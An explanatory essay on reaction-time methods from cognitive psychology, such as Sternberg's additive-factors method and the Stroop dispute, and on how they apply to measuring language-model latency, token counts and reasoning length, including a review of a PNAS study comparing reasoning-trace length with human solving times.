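The summation test would be uninformative if each factor added a fixed number of milliseconds to every response, since any mechanism would then pass. Roberts and Sternberg checked that this was not the case in their data, which came from four experiments in which people detected, identified or classified signals or performed two overlapping tasks. They worked out which combinations of statistics the cascade model allowed and compared these with the observed ones. Even the best-fitting cascade had too much variance.

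In all five data sets they analysed, only the stage model with independent durations passed the tests. Sternberg writes that the alternate-pathways model "fails miserably for variances". This is strong evidence about those experiments, because the stage model could have failed the same tests. But it doesn't rule out every overlapping model, and it supports only stages with independent durations. Sternberg acknowledges that there are few ways to distinguish stage models without the independence assumption from some of their competitors.

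### The dispute over the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in green ink, and faster when the word and the colour agree. Tom Stafford and colleagues tested 20 people with five levels of colour saturation and three kinds of word: congruent, neutral and incongruent. Paler colours and conflicting words both slowed responses, and the two effects were additive.

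Stafford and Kevin Gurney argued in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages* (2011) that the result doesn't require two stages. They simulated the task with existing models. According to Stafford's summary, *it isnt simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), a one-stage system produced the pattern just as well as a two-stage system. Stafford and Gurney concluded that the assumptions of the additive-factors method were untenable.

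Sternberg replied in 2013 that he had never claimed that additivity implies stages, only that it supports them. Researchers can choose between theories that make the same prediction by testing their other predictions. In his account of the Stroop result, saturation affects the stage that discriminates the colour, and the conflicting word affects another stage that retrieves and pronounces the colour's name. People also have to recognise the word, but they may do so while discriminating the colour.

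He also checked whether the single-process model was additive at all. If it were, the cost of a conflicting word would be the same at every saturation, and so would the benefit of a matching one. These are the simulated differences, in arbitrary units:

| Saturation | Incongruent minus neutral | Neutral minus congruent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.77 | 2.15 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
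| 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.47 | 1.04 |

A matching word speeds responses more than twice as much with the palest colour as at a saturation of 0.8. The slowdown from a conflicting word falls and then rises again. These interactions are large and systematic. Stafford and Gurney had not fitted the model to their data, and doing so might have constrained it further.

Sternberg also found the model implausible. Its inputs are "locked", which means that a pale colour delays recognition of the word as much as it delays discrimination of the colour. Stafford and Gurney had concluded that their models needed this feature to produce additive effects. But how quickly people recognise a printed word probably depends mainly on its brightness contrast with the background, which the experimenters had kept constant. In a second experiment, they showed a white word beside a coloured patch, so the patch's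 saturation could hardly have affected how legible the word was. The results were similar.

Stafford and Gurney were right that additive effects on the mean don't imply stages, as the cascade and alternate-pathways models had already shown. But the simulated differences count heavily against their counterexample.

Sternberg concedes that in the other rival models (cascade, overlapping and alternate-pathways), effects are additive because there are distinct processes and each factor influences only one of them. These models therefore don't weaken the evidence that an experimenter can change one process without changing the other, but they do weaken the evidence that one process finishes before the other begins. So when digit clarity and response familiarity have additive effects, this is stronger evidence that identifying the digit and selecting the response are distinct processes than that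 they happen one after the other.

### Parallel processes that look serial

A person processes items serially when dealing with one at a time, and in parallel when dealing with several at once, even if some finish before others. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, James Townsend (1990) argues that the two can look alike but that experimenters can and should distinguish them. For example, each extra digit in Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment added 38 milliseconds to the response time, an increase that either kind of processing could produce.

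Suppose each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average and its duration follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has been running. A serial scan of four digits then takes 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds on average. Now suppose all four comparisons start together and share a fixed capacity. Each runs at a quarter of full speed, but because there are four of them, the average wait for the first to finish is still 38 milliseconds. The other three then share the same capacity, so the average wait for the next is again 38 milliseconds, and likewise for the last two. The total time has the same average as the serial scan, 152 milliseconds, and the same distribution. Response times at different list lengths therefore can't distinguish the two systems, however much data is collected.

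A factorial experiment can do better if each factor affects a different process. Suppose two processes each take 200 milliseconds, and each of two factors can lengthen a different one to 260 milliseconds.

| Arrangement | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 400 | 460 | 520 |
| Together, waiting for both | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| Together, stopping at the faster | 200 | 200 | 260 |

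Only the serial arrangement produces additive effects here. When the response has to wait for both parallel processes, slowing the second adds nothing if the first is already slow. When the response needs only the faster process, slowing either one has no effect unless the other is also slow. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) describes systems factorial technology, a family of methods for detecting such patterns across the whole distribution of reaction times, which supports stronger conclusions than comparing means.

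Real tasks may mix the two arrangements. In *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, Schweickert (1978) borrowed a technique for scheduling projects. If one person paints the walls while another builds a cupboard, a delay to the quicker job may not delay the whole project. The critical path is the sequence of jobs whose durations add up to the total time. Two factors that affect different processes have additive effects only if both processes lie on the critical path. Otherwise they usually interact, and the form of the interaction can help reveal the order of the processes. An interaction therefore doesn't have to mean that two factors affect the same operation, as it would in a model made up only of stages. Schweickert applied the method to a Stroop task.

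### Trading accuracy for speed

People can respond faster if they are willing to make more mistakes. Pachella saw this as a serious problem for interpreting reaction times, particularly when people make few errors. The cascade model helps to explain why. When performance is close to its limit, a small gain in the quality of a response can take much more time. In the earlier example, raising the criterion from 50 to 55 per cent of the final activation adds about 11 milliseconds, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent adds 69.

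Responding early in one condition could create or conceal an interaction. Suppose two factors have additive effects of 50 and 80 milliseconds, but people become impatient in the hardest condition and respond 40 milliseconds early. The factors will appear to interact. If the factors do interact, adding 40 milliseconds in the hardest condition, the same impatience will make them look additive. The only sign of the impatience may be a few extra errors in that condition.

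The obvious precaution is to compare error rates. In the sleep-deprivation experiment that Sternberg reanalysed, lack of sleep had virtually no effect on the accuracy of the responses people gave, so the reaction times probably don't reflect a change in how carefully people answered, although the missing responses complicate this conclusion.

*Modern mental chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) describes a more direct method, speed–accuracy decomposition. On some trials, a signal tells people to respond immediately, even if they have to guess. Their accuracy at each moment indicates how much information they had gathered by then. The method is also relevant to the dispute about cascades, because a process that releases no output until it has finished should give people no information to guess from before then.

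### Averages that hide individuals

A theory of processing stages describes what happens in one person's mind, but researchers often test it on a group average. If two people have interactions of +40 and −40 milliseconds, their average interaction is zero, so the group data look additive even though neither person's data are.

Smith and Little used the additive-factors method to show that averages can be misleading. They simulated experiments with two factors, four participants and 400 reaction times per participant in each of the four conditions. The factors interacted for only some of the participants. Testing each participant separately detected even the smallest interactions more than 90 per cent of the time.

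The standard group analysis did about as well only when all four participants had the interaction. If one did not, its chance of finding an interaction fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30. When half the participants or fewer had it, the group analysis very rarely found one, so a researcher could have reported additive effects even though half the participants had an interaction. Simulating more participants, up to 128, made the group analysis more sensitive but still didn't reveal that some participants had the interaction and others did not.

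Smith and Little chose this sharp division for their demonstration and acknowledge that averaging is often harmless. They recommend collecting many trials from a few people and treating each person as a separate replication of the experiment. If the factors interact for some people and not for others, that also bears on the theory, because a fixed sequence of stages should be much the same in everyone. A cascade or a network of serial and parallel processes could allow for such differences more easily.

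### When no significant interaction is not enough

Because an imprecise experiment can miss an interaction, Sternberg recommends calculating the largest interaction that would still have been non-significant. In the keystroke experiment by Smulders and colleagues, the interaction was only 2 milliseconds, with a standard error of 5. But with 14 people, an interaction of up to about 11 milliseconds would have been non-significant, which is almost half of the 25-millisecond effect of the extra keystrokes.

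Sternberg borrows an equivalence test from drug research. In its usual version, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the interaction must lie within bounds chosen in advance. For Smulders's data, the interval runs from about −7 to 11 milliseconds, so the experiment would pass with bounds of ±12 milliseconds but not with bounds of ±2.5 milliseconds, a tenth of the smaller effect. Even if the estimated interaction were exactly zero, passing the stricter test would require a standard error of about 1.5 milliseconds, and therefore roughly eleven times as much data.

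Choosing the bounds requires judgement. For pure measures, Sternberg suggests dividing the average size of the effects that should be absent by the average size of those that should be present, and accepting a ratio of, for example, 10 per cent or less. For the early and late parts of Smulders's reaction times, the averages are 2.5 and 27.5 milliseconds, a ratio of about 9 per cent, so the experiment narrowly passes. This is considerably stronger evidence for two stages than the total reaction time alone, but the ratio ignores how precise the estimates are.

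### Milliseconds and logarithms

In the invented digit-naming times that were additive, naming took 400 milliseconds at baseline, 450 with a degraded digit, 480 with an unfamiliar response and 530 with both. If the effects were additive on a log scale, each difficulty would multiply the time by a constant, and the time with both would be 400 × 1.125 × 1.2 = 540 milliseconds. These are different claims about how the process works, and the same data can't fit both.

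The two predictions differ here by only 10 milliseconds, so an experiment with a standard error of 5 milliseconds could barely distinguish them. Larger effects widen the gap. If each difficulty doubled the time, the additive prediction would be 1,200 milliseconds and the multiplicative one 1,600.

Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If degrading a digit slowed familiar responses but sped up unfamiliar ones, no transformation that preserves the order of the times could make the effects additive. If degradation slowed both kinds of response by different amounts, such a transformation could remove the interaction. Smith and Little point out that many psychological measures preserve only the order of the quantity researchers want to measure, and that researchers don't know the transformation relating the two.

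Additivity on a transformed scale may not indicate separate processes at all. Sternberg gives an example from experiments in which people try to detect faint patterns of stripes. If two patterns have stripes of nearly the same width, a single detector in the visual system may respond to both, and adding the second pattern amounts to increasing the contrast of the first. With a suitable S-shaped curve relating contrast to detection, the odds of missing the combined pattern are

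odds = e^(−a) × e^(−b·y1) × e^(−b·y2)

where y1 and y2 are the contributions of the two patterns and a and b are constants. Taking logarithms gives −a − b·y1 − b·y2, so the two patterns have perfectly additive effects on the log odds even though one detector does all the work. In one set of the data that Sternberg examined, this single-detector model fitted very well and a model with two detectors failed.

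The choice of scale therefore has to be justified by a theory of how the parts combine. For successive stages, whose durations add up, the right scale is milliseconds. But researchers often take logarithms of reaction times before analysing them, because a few very slow responses can distort an average. A test for an interaction then checks whether the effects multiply. Two stages could produce times of exactly 400, 450, 480 and 530 milliseconds, but the logarithms of these times would show an interaction, which would appear to be evidence against stages.

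## Architecture and latency: which assumptions hold for a language model

Language models, like people, take time to respond, but much of a model's response time may be unrelated to the problem it is solving. How engineers build and serve the model determines whether several assumptions behind Donders's and Sternberg's methods hold, before anyone runs an experiment on reasoning.

### What latency consists of

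A request usually goes to a server that handles many users, and it may have to wait its turn. The server then runs the whole prompt through the model in one forward pass, which also produces the first token of the response. Each later token normally takes another pass. For a response of n tokens,

latency = queueing + reading the prompt + (step 2 + step 3 + ... + step n)

In *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) give a version of this equation that includes some smaller terms, such as the time to split text into tokens. They also warn that researchers use "latency" for at least four intervals, from the processor's computing time alone to the user's whole wait, including the network. These intervals can differ tenfold for the same model on the same hardware.

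Suppose a model receives a 500-token problem, writes a 600-token reasoning trace and gives a 10-token answer. A harder problem of the same length leads to an 800-token trace. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports a reading time of about 0.03 milliseconds per prompt token for a model with 7 billion weights. Suppose also that each generation step takes 20 milliseconds, as in an example in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025).

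| Part of the latency | Easier problem (s) | Harder problem (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reading the prompt | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Writing the trace and answer | 12.18 | 16.18 |
| Total | 12.70 | 16.70 |

The 4-second difference comes from 200 extra tokens at 20 milliseconds each. When queueing time and generation speed are the same for both requests, the difference in latency is proportional to the difference in token count. But if the easier request had waited 4.5 seconds in the queue instead of 0.5, both requests would have taken equally long.

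A model reads much faster than it writes. A hundred extra tokens in the prompt add about 3 milliseconds, while a hundred extra tokens in the trace add 2 seconds. A confusing sentence also takes no longer to read than a clear one with the same number of tokens. Bad wording can therefore slow a model only by changing what it writes, whereas a badly printed digit slows a person's perception of the digit.

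Queueing is harder to ignore. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and the server handles one at a time. If the server is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average response time is the processing time divided by 1 − ρ. Singh and colleagues calculate that this is twice the processing time when the server is busy half the time, and ten times when it is busy 90 per cent of the time. The 12.2 seconds of work in the example would take 24 or 122 seconds on average. Real servers process several requests together, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, in one test that Agrawal and colleagues describe, 60 per cent of requests to a widely used serving program waited more than 25 seconds before processing began.

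### How serving changes the seconds

At each step, the server spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory. It can use the same load for several users' requests, so it groups them into a batch. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) gives a formula for the time per output token:

time per token = d + e·B + f·B·x

Here B is the number of requests in the batch, x is the length of the input, and d, e and f are constants. A request therefore runs more slowly when other people's requests join its batch. Many servers add and remove requests after every token, so the speed can change partway through a trace.

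Hardware and software also affect latency. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same image-recognition model, on the same device, took 2.3 milliseconds with one software package and 285 with another.

Caching can make a language model respond faster on a second trial, which in a person would look like learning from practice. A server may store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request starts the same way. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* found that reading time increased linearly with the number of tokens that were not in the cache. At 0.03 milliseconds per uncached token, a 10,000-token prompt takes about 0.3 seconds the first time and 0.015 seconds when the server has already stored 9,500 of the tokens.

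With speculative decoding, the number of tokens a large model produces no longer equals the number of forward passes it runs. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with one of its own. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports that the method made a large model two to three times as fast, and proves that it leaves the probability of every possible output unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, the large model needed nine passes to produce a 38-token sentence.

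The gain depends on how well the small model predicts the text. If it drafts γ tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with probability α, independently of the others, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens

With five drafted tokens, this comes to 3.7 tokens per pass when α is 0.8 and 2.4 when it is 0.6. At 20 milliseconds per pass, and ignoring the small model's own time, a 600-token trace takes 3.3 seconds at the higher α and 5.0 at the lower. The difference comes from how predictable the text is to the small model, since both traces are the same length. An experimenter who made a problem's numbers more unusual could therefore lengthen the response time without adding any tokens.

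The method also distorts the distribution of times, because tokens arrive in bursts. When Agrawal and colleagues tested it on a model with 70 billion weights, about three quarters of the intervals between tokens were close to zero. The median time per token fell by a factor of 1.3, but the slowest one per cent of requests became slower. Tests that compare whole distributions of reaction times, like those of Roberts and Sternberg, would detect these bursts as well as any effects of the model's own processing.

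This can change what the model writes, although in principle it shouldn't. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the two fours are added first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Changing the batch size can change the order, and when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can determine which one is chosen. All the later text may then be different.

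In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) tested a small model set always to pick the most probable token. Within 128 tokens, speculative decoding changed the text for 60 per cent of 150 prompts, and processing prompts in batches of four changed it for 69 per cent. When they repeated 60 of the responses with the original set-up, none changed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a much larger model produced 80 different texts. When the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

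For reasoning models, the effect on length can be large. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same problems on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of response length across the 12 set-ups averaged about 9,200 tokens per competition mathematics problem. With more precise arithmetic, it was zero. Counting tokens instead of seconds therefore removes the direct effect of a busy server, but not its indirect effect through rounding. If rounding doesn't make traces longer or shorter on average, it only adds noise. An experimenter should still run the conditions in a mixed order, so that the hard problems don't all run when the server is busy.

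### What one latency study can show

In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025) timed six systems on 1,766 multiple-choice questions about oral and maxillofacial surgery. The three systems built for speed, including GPT-4o, had median times of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The three built for reasoning, including OpenAI's o3, took 2.1 to 3.1 seconds. Each reasoning system answered 4 to 6 per cent more of the questions correctly than the faster system from the same company.

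A more than tenfold difference across three companies' products is unlikely to be due to queueing. The response times are good evidence that the reasoning systems do much more work per question, but they don't show what that work is. The researchers told the models not to explain their answers, so that the time would reflect reasoning and not wordiness. But a hidden reasoning trace is also text and takes time to generate. Without token counts, it is impossible to tell whether a response took longer because the trace was longer or because the server was slower.

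The study's finer comparison, between o3's right and wrong answers, is much weaker. The median time was 2.5 seconds on questions it got wrong and 2.0 on those it got right. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the model extends its search for an answer when its early reasoning fails. However, each request contained ten questions, and they recorded only one response time per request. All ten answers, right or wrong, therefore had the same recorded time, so the result shows only that slower requests tended to contain more errors. Even with separate times, hard questions could cause both longer traces and more mistakes without any search having failed first.

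Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one case at a time, which avoided the shared clock, and recorded tokens as well as latency. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the model produced an average of 72 tokens with a latency of 34.7. The text gives the unit as milliseconds, but a table gives it as seconds. Seconds are far more plausible, because 72 tokens in 35 milliseconds would be about 2,000 tokens a second. If the unit is seconds, the model took almost half a second per recorded token. Most of that time was probably spent on something other than the recorded text, such as a hidden trace or a queue, but we can't tell which from the latency.

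### Adding up tokens

The token counts of a trace's segments always add up to its total length, so segments of 120 and 80 tokens make 200 together. Donders had no such guarantee for reaction times. Summation there is a hypothesis, and an interaction between two factors might mean only that the durations don't add up. Sternberg points out that when the combination rule is known, as it is from physics for voltages at the scalp, an experimenter can test separately whether each process can be changed without changing the other. If two factors interact in their effects on reasoning length, at least one of them must have changed more than its own segment.

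The segment lengths add up to the total however the text is cut, even at a random word, so this isn't evidence that the segments are stages. It doesn't rule out alternate pathways either. Suppose a model solves half of its problems by algebra and half by trial and error. Every trace then has an algebra segment and a trial-and-error segment, one of which is empty, and the lengths still add up. If one factor lengthens only the algebra and another lengthens only the trial and error, their effects on the mean length are additive, as with the flash and the sound.

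Nor does exact summation carry over to seconds. The time per token grows with the length of the text the model has to consult, which includes what it has already written. Suppose each token takes 20 milliseconds plus 0.001 milliseconds for every token before it. One factor adds 1,000 tokens to the first segment of a trace and another adds 2,000 to the second, with no interaction. When both are present, each of the 2,000 has 1,000 more tokens before it, which adds

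2,000 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 milliseconds

The two factors have exactly additive effects on token count, but their effects on latency show a 2-second interaction. A researcher with only the latencies might wrongly conclude that the two factors affect the same operation.

Because a language model generates one token at a time, written segments can't overlap, but the computation behind them can. While the model writes the last words of an equation, it may already be working out the result. Attention reads the internal vectors stored for earlier tokens, and these can hold more than the tokens' identities, so they could carry a half-finished calculation that doesn't appear in the text. Token counts therefore measure how much the model writes about each operation, and they reflect the operation's duration only if the model performs it while writing about it.

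### Earlier text and selective influence

Every token in a trace can affect every later one, which is the most serious threat to selective influence. Sternberg explains that if process A influences process B, anything that changes A will also change B indirectly, so the experimenter can't show that the two are separately modifiable. He makes an exception when B uses information that A supplies, as a calculation uses numbers someone has just read, provided that the change to A doesn't alter how B operates.

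In the problem of Weng's wages, the model has to find the expression 12 × 50/60 and then calculate it. Confusing wording might add 50 tokens to finding the expression. If the model still arrives at the same expression and calculates it in the same way, the influence of the wording stays within Sternberg's exception. But the model might instead write 12 × 0.8333, which is harder to calculate, or it might check its result twice after working through the wording at length. In either case, the wording would affect both operations.

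Adding an instruction to a task raises the same difficulty for Donders's subtraction method. The instruction "also explain your choice" is in the model's context for every token it generates, so it may change the whole response rather than only add an explanation at the end. Külpe's objection to pure insertion applies to models at least as much as to people.

However, the experimenter can see where the extra tokens are. Reaction time is a single number, and Smulders and colleagues needed a brain recording to divide it. A readable trace can be divided into segments, and the length of each may be a pure measure of one operation. If confusing wording adds 50 tokens to the set-up and 2 to the calculation, while larger numbers add 3 to the set-up and 90 to the calculation, the case for selective influence is good, whatever the pattern in the total token counts. This inference requires a reliable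 rule for marking the boundary between segments, and the rule can't depend on their lengths.

### Layers without reaction times

Layer depth has no natural equivalent of reaction time, because an ordinary forward pass runs every layer even after the prediction has settled. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of the weights in a layer for a given token, but they also normally run every layer.

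To measure response time in layers, a researcher has to impose a rule for which layer counts. A settling rule picks the layer after which the prediction no longer changes materially, while an early-exit rule stops the pass once the model's confidence is high enough. The result depends on the threshold. Suppose the probability of the final answer first exceeds 50 per cent at layer 20 and 90 per cent at layer 29. A factor that delays only the last part of this rise would clearly increase the measured depth under a 90 per cent threshold but would not change it under a 50 per cent threshold.

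The cascade objection applies in full to language models. All later layers can use what a layer adds to the residual stream, so one operation can start from another's partial results while further layers are still completing them, much as in McClelland's model. Additive effects on settling depth would therefore be weak evidence that one operation finishes before the next starts. The comparison isn't exact, because McClelland's processes run continuously, whereas a layer runs only once per token. Two operations can overlap only if at least one spans several layers.

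Depth is also limited by the model's number of layers. If an answer normally settles at layer 20 and two factors separately delay it by 6 and 8 layers, additive effects would put it at layer 34 when both are present. A 32-layer model has no layer 34, so the effects will appear to interact even if they come from separate operations. Because depth is measured in whole layers, rounding may also hide small interactions.

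### Practice, fatigue and repeated trials

In other respects a model is a better subject than a person. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and an experimenter can start every trial in a new conversation. Practice, fatigue and memory of the previous question then can't affect its answers. Hassanein and colleagues started a new conversation for each of their three prompts. Nguyen and colleagues put ten questions in one request, so the earlier questions could have influenced the later answers.

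This control has limits. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that companies may replace the model behind a name without telling users, so an experiment that runs for several weeks may test more than one model. Using an open-weight model avoids this problem. Even with fixed weights, though, a model has had more practice at some tasks than others, because some kinds of problem are much more common in its training text. Differences in performance between familiar and unfamiliar problems therefore still partly reflect practice.

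Fresh conversations make it possible to ask the same question thousands of times, which would be pointless with a person, who would remember the answer. Suppose that reasoning length has a standard deviation of 300 tokens in each of the four conditions of a two-factor experiment. With n responses per condition, the standard error of the interaction is

300 × √(4/n) = 600/√n

A hundred responses per condition give a standard error of 60 tokens, and 3,600 reduce it to 10. The larger experiment needs 14,400 responses, or about 9 million tokens at 600 tokens per response, which is practical for a model of moderate size. An experimenter could then test whether the interaction is negligible within narrow bounds, or compare the variances and whole distributions that distinguish stages from alternate pathways.

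The variance of the total length is

Var(u + v) = Var(u) + Var(v) + 2 × Cov(u, v)

where u and v are the lengths of the two segments and Cov is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The tests for stages with independent durations require it to be zero. In a model that consults its earlier text, there is little reason to expect this, since a long set-up may well lead to a long calculation. But the experimenter can count both segments in every response and calculate the covariance, which is impossible with a single reaction time.

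The spread of lengths depends partly on how randomly the program picks each token, which the experimenter chooses. Yuan and colleagues add that variation between runs mixes the model's own uncertainty with rounding errors. Responses to one question describe only that question, however many there are, so researchers should treat different questions as separate replications, as Smith and Little recommend for different people.

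### When the model stops

Training shapes the probability of the token that ends a response, as it does for any other token. A model may have learned to check every answer, even the answer to 2 + 2, or to stop as soon as it has a plausible result. If its developers rewarded short responses, it may leave out steps it would otherwise write. Reasoning length therefore partly reflects habit, like a person's tendency to answer quickly or carefully.

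Some checking habits would not invalidate an additivity test. Suppose a model needs 100 tokens to set up a problem, or 150 if the wording is difficult, and 200 tokens to calculate the answer, or 300 if the numbers are large. The table shows the total length under four checking habits.

| Habit | Neither difficulty | Difficult wording | Large numbers | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
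| No check | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 | 0 |
| Always an 80-token check | 380 | 430 | 480 | 530 | 0 |
| A check half as long as the solution | 450 | 525 | 600 | 675 | 0 |
| An 80-token check after solutions of more than 420 tokens | 300 | 350 | 400 | 530 | 80 |

A fixed check doesn't change either effect. A proportional check makes both effects 50% larger, so subtraction would overestimate the length of each operation, but the effects remain additive. Only the last habit produces an interaction, and it does so even though setting up and calculating are entirely separate. If the company doesn't hide the traces, reading them would show where the extra 80 tokens came from.

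The experimenter can also stop the model too early by setting a token limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B a set of school mathematics problems with its reasoning mode switched off. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59 per cent of the responses were cut off and 52 per cent were correct. With a limit of 1,024, almost none were cut off and 93 per cent were correct. With reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, every response ran out of tokens during the reasoning trace. The mean reasoning length was therefore 256 tokens and could not reflect differences in difficulty.

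## Correlational evidence: reasoning length and human reaction time

Language models tend to produce longer reasoning traces on problems that take people longer to solve. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues reported this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025). They compared total human reaction time with total reasoning length, so they did not test for stages. But their result bears on whether reasoning length varies with difficulty as reaction time does, and researchers have debated it since.

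### Seven tasks and two kinds of correlation

De Varda and colleagues gave people and models the same problems in seven tasks. The table combines counts from two later papers that used the same material, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026).

| Task | What it requires | Problems | People |
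|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | Sums written in digits | 84 | 60 (both formats) |
| Verbal arithmetic | Sums written in words | 84 | 60 (both formats) |
| Syllogisms | Deduction from premises | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Inferring one relation from others | 86 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Common-sense judgements about short stories | 144 | 58 |
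| ARC | Working out a rule from coloured grids and applying it | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

The main analysis used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The released data also cover five other open-weight reasoning models and, for comparison, DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate reasoning trace. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, de Varda counted tokens instead of seconds because hardware affects processing time.

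Within each task, the researchers correlated reasoning length with the average time people took on each problem. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The seven correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of about 0.57. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, so in a typical task, reasoning length left about two thirds of the variation in human time unexplained.

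Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but this comes from only seven points, one for each task. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. If the tasks were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to just under 1. They were not a random sample, and they differ in many ways besides how much reasoning they need. A short story, for example, takes longer to read than a sum. In ARC, people must also build their answer by editing a grid, and Wang found that even the quickest quarter of wrong attempts involved a median of 16 edits. Human time on ARC therefore includes a good deal of editing, whereas the model's reasoning length excludes its final answer.

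DeepSeek-V3 serves as a control because it wasn't trained to write long reasoning traces. When Hu and colleagues reran the models on every task except ARC, the mean correlation with human time was 0.64 for R1 and 0.56 for V3, so most of the correlation on these tasks doesn't depend on that training. For ARC, Wang used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the problems, and found values from 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models and −0.05 for V3. But V3 solved fewer than 5 per cent of the ARC puzzles, so the length of its responses may be a poor measure of how hard each puzzle was.

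### Three criticisms and the replies

In 2026, PNAS published three letters criticising the study, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that nobody had changed the length of the trace to see how this affected accuracy. They did so on six of the tasks with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using conditions from no trace to a high reasoning-effort setting. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. They also compared 12 sums with one- or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that developers train models on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, and that the models simply reproduce this pattern.

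Longer traces didn't improve accuracy, but that isn't very damaging, since someone who knows that 7 + 5 is 12 wouldn't do better with another minute to think. The condition without a trace is a more serious problem. If the model answers just as well without writing a trace, the work needed to answer doesn't happen in the trace, and the trace's length can't be the duration of that work. This result won't hold for every model. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, smaller models calculated far more accurately when they could write a trace.

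De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and reflect recognised sources of difficulty, such as carrying and the number of digits in arithmetic. The critics had also pointed to long traces for trivial problems such as 2 + 2. According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, De Varda and colleagues answered that models start from a low minimum and write more as problems get harder. Hu and Wang's own tests support this for arithmetic. Models used more tokens on harder sums in almost every comparison, though the size of the effect varied between models and kinds of sum.

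In the letter, Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared them to a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel 20 kilometres than 10, but this does not show that they move in the same way. De Varda and colleagues answered that the correlation is real and needs explaining, and that their claim concerns what the problems demand, not the steps people and models take to meet those demands. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes the main point for anyone looking for processing stages, since those stages are the steps their claim leaves out.

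Hu argued that a trace may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce its next tokens without describing the calculation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be accurate for its length to predict how long people take, just as people's accounts of their own thinking don't have to be accurate. De Varda had told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably takes a more abstract form. The reply defends the correlation well, but it doesn't justify using token counts to measure how long operations take.

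### Turning the effort setting up and down

Some models have a setting for reasoning effort. Hu and Wang used it to test whether the correlation between reasoning length and human reaction time depends on effort. (Hu appears to have written the letter about scaffolding.) They ran two sizes of gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks other than ARC. They considered that the correlation might rise with effort, peak at medium effort or stay the same.

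The correlation between reasoning length and human reaction time hardly changed with the model's reasoning effort setting. Across tasks, it was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, the individual correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, but their average hardly differed between settings. The cross-task figures are imprecise because they come from only six tasks. A correlation of 0.89 from six points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.99.

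For the correlations within tasks, Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The three factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the results were about 2.4 times as probable if effort made no difference as under the alternative hypothesis. Researchers conventionally require a ratio of at least 3 to call evidence even moderate, so these results are inconclusive.

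A more basic problem with the experiment was that, on arithmetic, the models used almost the same average number of tokens at low and high effort. Hu and Wang had warned that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the effort setting failed to change the length of the traces. Numeric and verbal arithmetic, each with two models, made up four of the twelve cases in the analysis, so a third of the data was almost uninformative. The setting had more effect on formal logic and relational reasoning, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks.

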